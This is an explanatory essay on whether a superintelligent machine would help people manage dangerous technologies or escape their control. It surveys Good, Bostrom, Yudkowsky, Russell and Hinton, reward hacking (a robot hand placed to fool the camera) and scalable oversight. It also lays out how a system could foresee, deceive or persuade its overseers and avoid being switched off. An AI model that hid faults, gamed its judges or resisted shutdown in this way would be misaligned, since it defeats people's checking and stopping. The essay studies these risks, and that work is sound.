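# Would a smarter-than-human machine help people control technology, or escape their control?

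## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

Computers already beat people at many separate intellectual tasks. A machine that beat them at nearly all such tasks would raise the questions of what people could do with its help and whether they could control it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), is the classic statement of both questions. It opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine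 would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote this passage usually leave out the sentence on survival and stop before the condition. That leaves only a forecast of very fast progress. The full passage also contains an argument for building the machine and a reason to worry about it. Good had helped to build and run early electronic computers at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre in the Second World War. Barrat reads the paper as the work of someone who had seen machines help defeat one mortal threat and now saw others coming, including the nuclear arms race.

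A few years before, Good (1962) had written in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that machines with the right motivation could make useful political and economic suggestions. He expected people to need this help because the machines would also cause overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once cheap robots did the work. He thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations.

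By 1998 Good no longer expected people to control the machines, though he did not withdraw his forecast of how capable they would be. In a biographical note for a computing award, which Barrat later read, he suspected that "survival" in his paper's opening sentence should be "extinction", because international competition would leave people unable to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Two questions

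Good's sentence on survival concerns whether an ultraintelligent machine could help people control other technologies, while his condition concerns whether people could control the machine. Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the other, but the two are easy to confuse. An optimist might argue that we would be safer with the machine because it would know how to contain an engineered virus, without considering what else it would do. A pessimist might argue that because nobody could control the machine, it could not help, but a machine beyond anyone's control might still do people good if its aims happened to be benign.

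But the benefit depends on some answer to the question of control. Suppose the machine produces a plan for containing the virus. People gain from the plan only if it works as described. They might check this themselves, have good grounds for trusting the machine, or keep the ability to halt the plan and undo it if it goes wrong. Each of these at least partly answers the question of whether the machine is under control. Checking is most effective when people can test the product. A vaccine, for example, can go through clinical trials even if no one understands how the machine designed it. But people want the machine because it can go beyond what they could devise, and the further a plan does so, the less of it they can check.

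"Some answer" need not include a way for people to overrule the machine. A machine that reliably aimed at human welfare could deliver the benefit without one, but somebody would still have to establish that it had that aim.

Good's condition is circular. The machine is supposed to explain how to control it, but its advice on that subject is worth having only if it is already docile, so the docility has to come from somewhere else. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Having that aim would break the circle, but this leaves open how to give it to them.

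### Control, and four things close to it

Good's machine is now called a superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Good's definition was slightly stronger, since he required the machine to exceed them in everything. An overseer is the person, group or weaker AI that supervises a system and can accept, reject or correct what it does. Control is the power to keep a system's effects within limits the overseer chose, including the power to correct or stop the system. An overseer can have control without dictating each step or being able to carry out any of them.

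The capability gap is how far a system's ability at a task exceeds its overseer's. The size and direction of the gap can vary by task, even for the same pair. For example, a surgeon is much better than a patient at surgery, but the patient is better at knowing where it hurts.

The example of the patient and the surgeon also shows the difference between four abilities that people often treat as one. Suppose the patient needs a new hip.

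A patient can predict the result of a hip replacement with almost no understanding of the operation. Understanding it would mean knowing why the surgeon cuts where she does, how the implant bears weight, and what would go wrong if either were different. But if the surgeon has replaced several hundred hips and nearly all of those patients walked well afterwards, he can reasonably expect to walk well too. His prediction is reliable only to the extent that his case resembles theirs.

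The patient can partly check the result without surgical knowledge, by seeing whether he can walk after some weeks. But an implant set at a slightly wrong angle may feel fine for years before it wears out. A second surgeon could find that fault at once with an X-ray, so the patient can rely on the second surgeon's check if he has some reason to trust him.

Until the anaesthetic takes effect, the patient can also stop the operation, however little he understands of it. After that, only other people in the room can stop it, and at some stage stopping would do him more harm than letting the surgeon finish.

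Control depends most directly on checking and stopping, and each is weak without the other. A patient who can refuse surgery but can't tell a good surgeon from a bad one doesn't know when to refuse. If he discovers ten years later that the surgery was faulty, he has checked correctly but too late to protect himself. Understanding and prediction matter because they let an overseer see trouble earlier.

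A power switch also doesn't guarantee that people can stop a machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes Good's 1970 argument that the machine could recommend who should operate it, picking older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. The switch works only if people use it, and the machine's advice could influence them. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

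### How a judgement becomes a lesson

Developers use reinforcement learning to shape much of a modern AI model's behaviour, rather than writing it rule by rule. The model tries things, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rules of a board game determine the score, but there is no formula for scoring a summary or advice, so developers rely on somebody's judgement.

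*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward predictor, learns from many such choices to estimate what the person would prefer. The system then trains using these estimates as its reward, because asking a person to judge every attempt would take far too much time. DeepMind (2017), which took part in the work, reported that about 900 pieces of human feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

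Developers of language models use the same approach on text. They can also replace the person with another model whose verdicts supply the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In one version, the judging model applies a set of written principles, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. A human or machine overseer that has to decide which answer is correct, or whether a given answer is correct, is called a judge.

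The reward depends only on the judge's verdict, so if the judge approves of bad work, training makes that kind of work more likely. The judge's random errors matter less because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the system can learn the pattern in consistent errors.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, an account of the same 2017 research, describes a system trained to grasp an object with a robot hand while human judges decided on screen whether it had succeeded. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked like a grasp. The judges were watching from a single angle, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains, and the system never had to learn the fine movements that real grasping takes. OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture as visual cues. Learning to score well with the judge without doing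 the task well is called reward hacking. Replacing the human judge with a machine does not remove the problem, and *AI Finds A Way* treats this case as more complex because two learned models may come to collude.

A harmless example became public in 2026. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, during which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. The models learned the habit because the reward favoured the wrong thing, not because they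 had tricked the judge.

### Scalable oversight

Both errors were easy to see once somebody looked in the right place. A second camera would have exposed the hand, and any reader can spot a goblin. It is a harder problem when the judge looks carefully and still cannot tell whether something is wrong. Researchers call the study of this problem scalable oversight, a term whose emphasis has shifted since it came into use.

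In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) considered a judge who is competent but short of time. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers care about how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the result. No one can spend hours on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that hides the mess under a rug does well on the quick check and badly on the thorough one. Amodei and colleagues assumed that the designers know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, but that the evaluation takes too long to repeat often. They proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of attempts, while the experimenters score every attempt. Such an agent has to learn which easily checked signs predict the result of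 the full evaluation, and when those signs stop being reliable.

Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, described the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us" on most of the skills a task needs. The supervision may be labels, reward signals or critiques. It must keep working after models reach roughly human level, including when they try to mislead their overseers or know things the overseers do not.

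Bowman and colleagues borrow an illustration from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A group of people without medical training tries to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice. They may not consult a clinician or the medical literature at any point, so they are in the hip patient's position but without a second surgeon to ask. The model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, along with much that is outdated, debunked or uninformed.

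The two definitions differ in whether more time would help. With a free afternoon, the office worker could judge the robot correctly, but the group without medical training could study the model's advice for a year and still be wrong about it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) puts both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of the behaviour being evaluated under one heading. Complexity matters more to the dispute over superintelligence, so "scalable oversight" here means the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their overseers at the task, and the methods researchers propose for doing so. Those methods remain mostly experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds progress in limited scenarios and no documented case of a frontier AI company using such protocols in production.

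### Four positions

The dispute has four main positions. One answers the question about other technologies, and the rest answer the question about the machine itself.

- A superintelligence would understand dangerous technologies better than people do and would help people manage them, which leads the philosopher Nick Bostrom to argue that the order in which these technologies arrive matters.
- People control things by being smarter than they are, so oversight fails once a system exceeds its overseers, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton challenges those who doubt this to find cases of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.
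- Control rests on what a system aims at and on the institutions around it, so a less capable overseer can control a more capable system.
- Help from AI can let a weaker overseer check a stronger system, for instance through debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge.

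## The case that a smarter machine would help manage other technologies

At the end of a short paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) considered whether people should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He argued in a few lines that a smarter machine would help manage other technologies. His argument has four steps.

1. If superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so people will have to take that gamble one day whatever they do now.
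2. Once it exists, a superintelligence could help people reduce other existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's long-term survival. Bostrom's example is advanced nanotechnology, which would build materials and machines molecule by molecule and which people might use in war or terrorism.
3. If superintelligence comes first, people may avoid the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, they face its risks and then, if they survive, the risks of superintelligence too.
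4. The total risk therefore seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Superintelligence could be the more dangerous of the two technologies and still be the better one to develop first, because people have to face its risks in either order.

The argument requires that a superintelligence could reduce the other risks. Bostrom thought it could because its abilities would be so broad that it would be better than any person both at research and at working out which policies lead to which results. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he added that a more capable system would make fewer mistakes and recognise sooner when a new technology called for precautions, so there would be fewer accidents. But wars and arms races can happen without anybody making a mistake. Bostrom expected those to end if the superintelligence formed a "singleton", a single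 power at the top of the world order with no rivals. Much of the safety he hoped for would therefore come from the machine's power rather than its advice.

This case depends on the machine's goals. Bostrom warned that developers might build it to serve only themselves, or might mistakenly give it a goal such as making paperclips, which it would pursue by turning the Earth into factories. Good had allowed for the same danger by adding the condition that the machine be docile. This is the danger Bostrom meant when he counted superintelligence as one danger instead of two, and he did not quantify it.

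### Which technology should come first

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, reached the same order for a slightly different reason. He based it on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and gave little weight to how dangerous each is in itself. He expected a great deal of help from AI, provided it was Friendly AI, his term for a system that keeps beneficial aims even as it improves itself. Nanotechnology could make the problem of AI worse, because it might provide enormously powerful computers. More computing power would let people build an AI with less understanding of how it works, but it would not make giving that AI good aims any easier.

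Yudkowsky also explained that people would want the help because a weapon usually takes less sophistication than the defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, people used smallpox in war before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. The same pattern threatened nanotechnologists' hope of developing shields before weapons.

His conclusion that AI should come before nanotechnology applies only to *Friendly* AI. He thought that a hostile AI with access to nanotechnology would be fatal.

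By 2014 Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to come before nanotechnology, but he no longer concluded that it should come as soon as possible. He pointed out that arguments for haste depend on the assumption that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives, whereas he expected the risk to fall over several decades. His main reason was that researchers had only recently begun working on how to control such a system, and most of their best ideas were no more than about ten years old. International cooperation might also improve in that time, though he left readers to judge how likely that was.

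He also weakened the premise that somebody will build superintelligence anyway. In the book, he claims only that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively stop. Even if that is true, it leaves open when a technology arrives, who builds it and in what circumstances.

Waiting for superintelligence also carries risk, which Bostrom described by distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk grows the longer people remain in a situation, as the risk of nuclear war does in a world of rival armed states. A step risk comes with a single transition, and hurrying doesn't reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. If the arrival of superintelligence is a step of this kind, its risk depends on how well people have prepared for it.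 Bostrom judged the state risk in 2014 to be low enough that a ten-year delay would add very little danger.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz 2017), a map of the book's arguments, includes one for starting work on a smarter-than-human machine early, though not for finishing it early. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only once a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts early has to use more primitive technology, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves society more years to prepare.

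### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation using numbers invented for illustration shows how much the conclusion depends on the effect of waiting. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10 percent risk of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30 percent risk. People would have to survive one and then the other, so the two chances of survival multiply.

| What happens | Calculation | Chance of survival |
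|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology | 0.70 | 70% |
| Nanotechnology comes first, and superintelligence is as risky as before | 0.90 × 0.70 | 63% |
| Nanotechnology comes first, and the delay cuts the risk of superintelligence to 20% | 0.90 × 0.80 | 72% |
| Superintelligence comes first but removes only half the risk from nanotechnology | 0.70 × 0.95 | 66.5% |
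| Superintelligence comes first and doubles the risk from nanotechnology | 0.70 × 0.80 | 56% |

The top two rows show Bostrom's 2003 argument, in which people gain seven percentage points if superintelligence comes first. In the third row, the years spent waiting have made superintelligence safer, so it is better for it to come later.

The two orders are equally good when the risk of superintelligence after the delay, *x*, satisfies 0.90 × (1 − *x*) = 0.70, which makes *x* about 0.22. Waiting is better if the delay brings the risk below about 22 percent.

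If nanotechnology carries risk *n* and superintelligence now carries risk *s*, delaying superintelligence is better when its later risk is below a break-even point of (*s* − *n*)/(1 − *n*). If *s* is about 30 percent and *n* is 1 percent, the break-even point is about 29 percent, so even a slight improvement in safety would justify the delay. If both risks are 10 percent, the break-even point is zero, and no amount of safety research would justify waiting. This fits Bostrom's remark that delay is most plausible if superintelligence is much riskier than the other technologies.

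The table leaves out the possibility that nanotechnology might not arrive during the delay. If people could hold back both technologies until the risk from superintelligence had dropped to 20 percent, and then build superintelligence first, they would have an 80 percent chance of survival, which is better than any row in the table.

The best choice for humanity may also differ from the one developers make. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a broadly similar model to estimate how much risk from AI is worth accepting. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. According to the post, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer. This is presumably because a developer with a somewhat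 safer system would be more willing to deploy it.

### AI that already helps to control other technology

Nobody can test Bostrom's claim on a superintelligence, but much narrower systems already help people control difficult technology.

Nuclear fusion is an early example of AI helping to control another technology. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. The fields need constant, fast adjustment because the plasma is unstable. In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported that they had trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then used it on a real tokamak. It commanded all 19 control coils and held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In 2024 a Princeton-led team used a learned model on a tokamak in San Diego to forecast a common instability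 up to 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough for the controller to avoid it.

Software security is more relevant to the dispute because it involves an opponent. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. By the spring of 2026, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily, the AI company Anthropic was claiming that its Mythos model could identify thousands of critical vulnerabilities. That claim concerns finding flaws, but somebody still has to repair each one, and then everyone who uses the program has to install the repair.

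In both fields, people could check whether the system had helped without understanding how it did so. Instruments measured the shape of the plasma, and testers could run a repaired program on the input that had broken the original.

These systems were also specialised. The plasma controller only set the voltages on some coils. If tools like these can make dangerous technologies safer, people can have part of the benefit Bostrom described without building a superintelligence, which weakens the case for hurrying to build one. But a tool that controls plasma or repairs software can't end an arms race, and ending arms races was a large part of what Bostrom hoped for.

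### Proofs that people can check before they understand them

Mathematics is a clearer example of people checking work that goes beyond what they understand. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from one AI agent answering one prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

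International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists several claimed results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras open since the 1940s. Mathematicians haven't confirmed either. They normally take months or years to review a major result, and so many papers could overwhelm human referees, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

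Many of the proofs therefore come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. A person or an AI system first states the theorem exactly, then writes the proof in enough detail for a machine to check. Lean checks that every step follows by fixed rules of logic from the axioms, earlier steps or theorems that have already passed the same check, and it rejects the whole proof if any step doesn't.

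A mathematician who trusts the proof-checking program Lean doesn't need to follow a proof or trust whoever wrote it. But she still has to read the theorem's statement carefully, because Lean can't check whether it's the theorem she wanted.

She doesn't need to know how the proof was produced either. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results. OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, according to International Business Times. That will make the discovery harder for historians to study, but the Lean check works without the prompts.

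Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter *Import AI*, describes a similar case from a startup called Physical Superintelligence. The company used a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model to work on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones and had been open since 2008. The company says the system completed a proof during the third day and that the proof passed Lean's proof checker. Both companies benefit from the story, but other people can check a Lean proof themselves once they have the file.

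Most of OpenAI's results don't yet have this protection. About 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). One day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others. A formal check also doesn't establish that a result is new or important.

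So a weaker party can safely use the work of a much stronger one when it can state exactly what it wants and mechanically check the result. Some software meets these conditions. An engineer can state precisely that a program must never read memory outside its own area, and an AI system could supply a proof for a machine to check. But nobody knows how to state in Lean that a new vaccine will be harmless or that a treaty will prevent a war, and only the vaccine can be tested in trials.

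### The same system helps attackers

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that a machine able to control dangerous technologies would also bring them about. Bostrom himself wrote that the first superintelligence would probably quickly develop any technology that people can now foresee. His list of likely products starts with mature molecular manufacturing, the technology whose risks superintelligence is supposed to remove. It also includes advanced weapons and fine-grained control of human moods and motives. So if superintelligence came first, people would still face nanotechnology soon afterwards, with a superintelligence already in the world.

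That may still be the better order, but it depends on who can use the machine. A single superintelligence with good aims can keep the new weapons to itself and use what it knows for defence. If many groups have systems of similar power, attackers get help too. The last row of the table covers this case. If superintelligence doubles the risk from nanotechnology instead of removing it, the chance of survival is 56 percent, compared with 63 percent if nanotechnology comes first and the wait does not improve safety.

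Limiting access to superintelligence means fewer attackers have it, but it also gives a few people more power over everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, expects rapid AI progress to bring large benefits but also challenges, including new risks from bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and technologies that nobody has yet anticipated. It separately lists the risk that whoever controls superintelligence will take over.

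*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025) introduces a strategy paper whose authors include Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They warn that systems that speed up research can also enable "rogue actors to engineer bioweapons and hack critical infrastructure". They do not think voluntary industry pauses can change this, because governments see the same systems as a route to military dominance.

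Anthropic's Mythos model shows how closely defence and attack can be related. Somebody has to find a flaw before it can be repaired, and whoever finds it can use it to attack until then. Anthropic declined to release the model publicly. X-Risk Daily reports that in May 2026 a senior White House official said the administration was studying an order requiring new models to be proven safe before release, much as drugs are. Another official then described the talk of an order as speculation. If Mythos had been useful only to defenders, the company and the government would have had little reason to hesitate.

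### Favouring defence

People who accept this objection often reply that society should try to influence which technologies arrive first. Bostrom named this approach differential technological development in 2002. In 2014 he argued that people should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from nature or other technologies.

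Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential Technology Development*, apply the idea to one risk at a time. They suggest delaying or halting innovations that increase the risk and favoring three kinds of technology that reduce it: defensive, safety and substitute. In work on dangerous viruses, for example, a fast way to make vaccines would be defensive, better laboratory containment would be a safety technology, and a research method that needs only harmless viruses would be a substitute.

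The order in which technologies arrive matters, even if all of them are inevitable. A vaccine that arrives two years before an engineered virus is worth far more than one that arrives two years after. People often overlook this when they argue that trying to steer technology is futile because, if one country cuts funding for a line of research, another will continue it. Bostrom noticed that scientists rarely make this argument when someone proposes to *increase* their funding, although the same reasoning would make the increase pointless.

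Speeding up a good technology is much easier than slowing down a bad one. Yudkowsky explained this by the number of people who have to cooperate. A single group with enough money can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes a majority, and giving one up usually takes everybody. A policy of differential development is therefore likely to speed up good technologies more than it slows down bad ones.

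It can also be hard to tell in advance which technologies are defensive. A system that finds software flaws protects a company that uses it on its own code, but endangers the company if an intruder gets it first. Superintelligence is the hardest case, since Bostrom thought it would increase some existential risks and reduce others. The principle alone therefore doesn't settle whether to hasten or delay it. That decision also requires estimates of how large the risks are and how quickly they are changing, and the numbers used above were invented.

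Proposals from 2026 apply the principle to the use of AI as well as to its development. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes recommendations for governments that face AI systems able to automate AI research. They include moving computing power and talent towards new applications of AI, managing the risks in a way that speeds up defensive uses, and investing in society's resilience. Another is to extend the American lead in AI to give the United States more time to manage the risks. But a country has to keep advancing to keep its lead, so this recommendation could speed up the technology whose risks the other recommendations are meant to limit.

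### Hurry or wait

Bostrom returns to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), but now asks what would be best for people who are alive today. They will all die anyway unless medicine changes greatly, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On this view, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to move quickly to a highly capable system and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

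This doesn't update the 2003 argument, which was about the survival of humanity, including future generations. A gamble that suits a person who would otherwise die of old age may be a bad one for a species that could last for millions of years. Bostrom acknowledges this in a note to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says he had planned to also analyse timing with the aim of minimising existential risk, but left that for later work that he might never do.

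In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads the new paper as a case for acceleration and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so Bostrom's model counts his interests, and he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, also wants to wait. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers agree with Bostrom's 2003 premise that people can't put off superintelligence forever, but they think people can slow it down enough for the world to be ready. They therefore disagree with his old conclusion over how much safer fourteen years of waiting would make superintelligence, and over what other dangers might arrive in the meantime.

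## The case that control depends on being smarter

Delaying superintelligence makes it safer only if people use the time to learn how to control it. Several well-known computer scientists have doubted that control will be possible, arguing that people control other things by being smarter than them.

In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would never die, he said, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

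Turing didn't explain the "therefore". Much of his talk was about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster would have one key for pleasure and another for pain, and the machine would come to favour whatever it associated with pleasure, much as developers now train AI models with rewards. Turing didn't ask whether the keys would still work on a machine far cleverer than the schoolmaster.

In another broadcast that year, Turing suggested that people might keep machines "in a subservient position" by turning off the power at strategic moments. In IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot treats this as a joke with some common sense in it, and thinks Turing was making fun of people who feared the machines. Turing stated the argument's conclusion early, but it isn't clear how seriously he meant it.

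### Gorillas and a challenge

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people facing smarter machines to gorillas facing people (the passage is reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). About ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is the question of whether people could keep their autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines.

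People endanger gorillas mostly by hunting them and clearing their forests, usually without ill will towards the species. So the comparison shows how a less intelligent species can be endangered even if nobody wants to harm it. But gorillas had no control over how humans developed, whereas engineers can design a machine, try to shape its goals, and test it before releasing it, even if they do these things badly.

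Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, connects the problem with Turing's remark. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever other people want or do. He argues that people have power over other species because of their intelligence, so if people build machines with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power forever over something more powerful than themselves. Russell thinks the danger comes from the machine's objectives. People will probably specify what they want incompletely, and a very competent machine, even without consciousness or malice, may act in advance to stop them from interfering with the objective they gave it.

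Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In his mathematical model, such a machine has no incentive to stop people switching it off, because their decision to do so is evidence that it has misjudged what they want. Russell accepts that superior machines are dangerous but doesn't think they must escape control.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, argues the case by asking for counterexamples. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asked the journalist Alex Kantrowitz how many cases he knew of in which something controls a thing much smarter than itself. "Zero," Kantrowitz replied. According to Zhao (2025), Hinton allows one exception, a baby's control over its mother.

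The word "much" makes Hinton's challenge hard to meet. A minister may direct scientists cleverer than she is, but Hinton can reply that the difference is too small to count. If the difference has to be larger than any between two people, nearly all the remaining cases involve people and other animals. No animal has tried to design safeguards for a more intelligent species, so we can't learn from these cases how well such safeguards would work. They're a reason to worry, but weak evidence that the first serious attempt would fail. Hinton doesn't treat failure as certain either. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports that he puts the chance of an AI takeover at "sort of 10% to 20%".

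In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped that Friendly AI would protect people from nanotechnology, but he is now far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They begin by noting that developers train an AI system until it behaves well but don't write its aims, and that many different aims could produce the same behaviour during training.

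Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. In the same way, a superintelligence might pursue things that satisfied its training only by coincidence, and people would be in its way. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would defeat people. Someone who plays the best chess program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him.

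### The argument in steps

These writers emphasise different parts of the argument. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The system can foresee what its overseer will do better than the overseer can foresee what the system will do. (Ability)
2. The system can hide its actions or misdescribe them without the overseer noticing. (Ability)
3. The system can persuade the overseer to approve its plans or leave it running. (Ability)
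4. The system has some reason to use these abilities to get past the overseer's limits. (Motive)
5. Nothing else would stop it. (Circumstances)

Therefore, oversight fails.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fifth premise, which people often leave out. For example, a prisoner can't walk through a wall even if he can predict what the guards will do, lie to them and charm them.

The three abilities would undermine the parts of control that matter most, checking and stopping. If the system can hide a fault, the overseer won't find it when she checks. If it can foresee when she will intervene, it can act first. And if it can persuade her that all is well, she won't want to stop it.

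The ability premises concern particular skills, so "smarter" is too vague. A machine could surpass every mathematician and still be poor at guessing what its overseer will check. But Russell expects that by the time machines are competent at everything, they will far exceed people in many areas, because computers are faster and have more memory and input bandwidth. The first three premises are therefore more plausible for a general system than for a specialised one.

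Being able to do something doesn't give someone a motive to do it. A brilliant accountant could embezzle money more easily than a mediocre one, but being brilliant doesn't make her want to. But Hinton thinks ability and motive are linked in AI. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he expects any competent AI to reach conclusions that nobody programmed into it. It might conclude, for example, that it should avoid being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it's off.

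This gives a system with almost any aim a reason to resist, but other aims may outweigh that reason. A system that cares more about following instructions than about finishing the task would let people stop it. So the fourth premise depends on which aims training produces. Russell, who is cautiously hopeful, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who are pessimistic, disagree most about this.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

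Some writers support this case with mathematics, which seems firmer than a comparison with gorillas. One result they use is the law of requisite variety, from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. He wrote that "only variety can destroy variety," meaning that a regulator can keep an outcome steady only if it has enough different responses to deal with the different disturbances.

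Suppose a gardener wants to keep a greenhouse at exactly 20 degrees. The temperature outside may be 5, 10, 15 or 20 degrees, and she can choose between two heaters. One has four settings, which make the greenhouse 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees warmer than it is outside, and the other has only two, which make it 0 or 10 degrees warmer.

| Outside | Inside, with four settings | Inside, with two settings |
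|---|---|---|
| 5° | 5 + 15 = 20° | 5 + 10 = 15° |
| 10° | 10 + 10 = 20° | 10 + 10 = 20° |
| 15° | 15 + 5 = 20° | 15 + 0 = 15° |
| 20° | 20 + 0 = 20° | 20 + 0 = 20° |

She can always reach 20 degrees with four settings, but with only two she will end up with at least two different indoor temperatures, however cleverly she uses them. In general, if there are *D* disturbances and *R* responses, at least one response must handle at least *D*/*R* disturbances. If those disturbances all lead to different outcomes under the same response, the regulator is left with at least *D*/*R* different outcomes.

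Applied to AI, the argument is that a superintelligence could do far more things than its overseers have responses for, so some of its actions will get past them.

But a regulator needs only enough variety in its responses to protect the outcome it is responsible for. If the plants grow well anywhere between 15 and 20 degrees, the heater with two settings protects them completely. When up to *k* disturbances lead to the same outcome under one response, the minimum number of outcomes falls from *D*/*R* to *D*/(*kR*). Similarly, an overseer can prevent an AI system from spending money by having the bank refuse every payment from its account, so she doesn't need a different response for each purchase it might plan.

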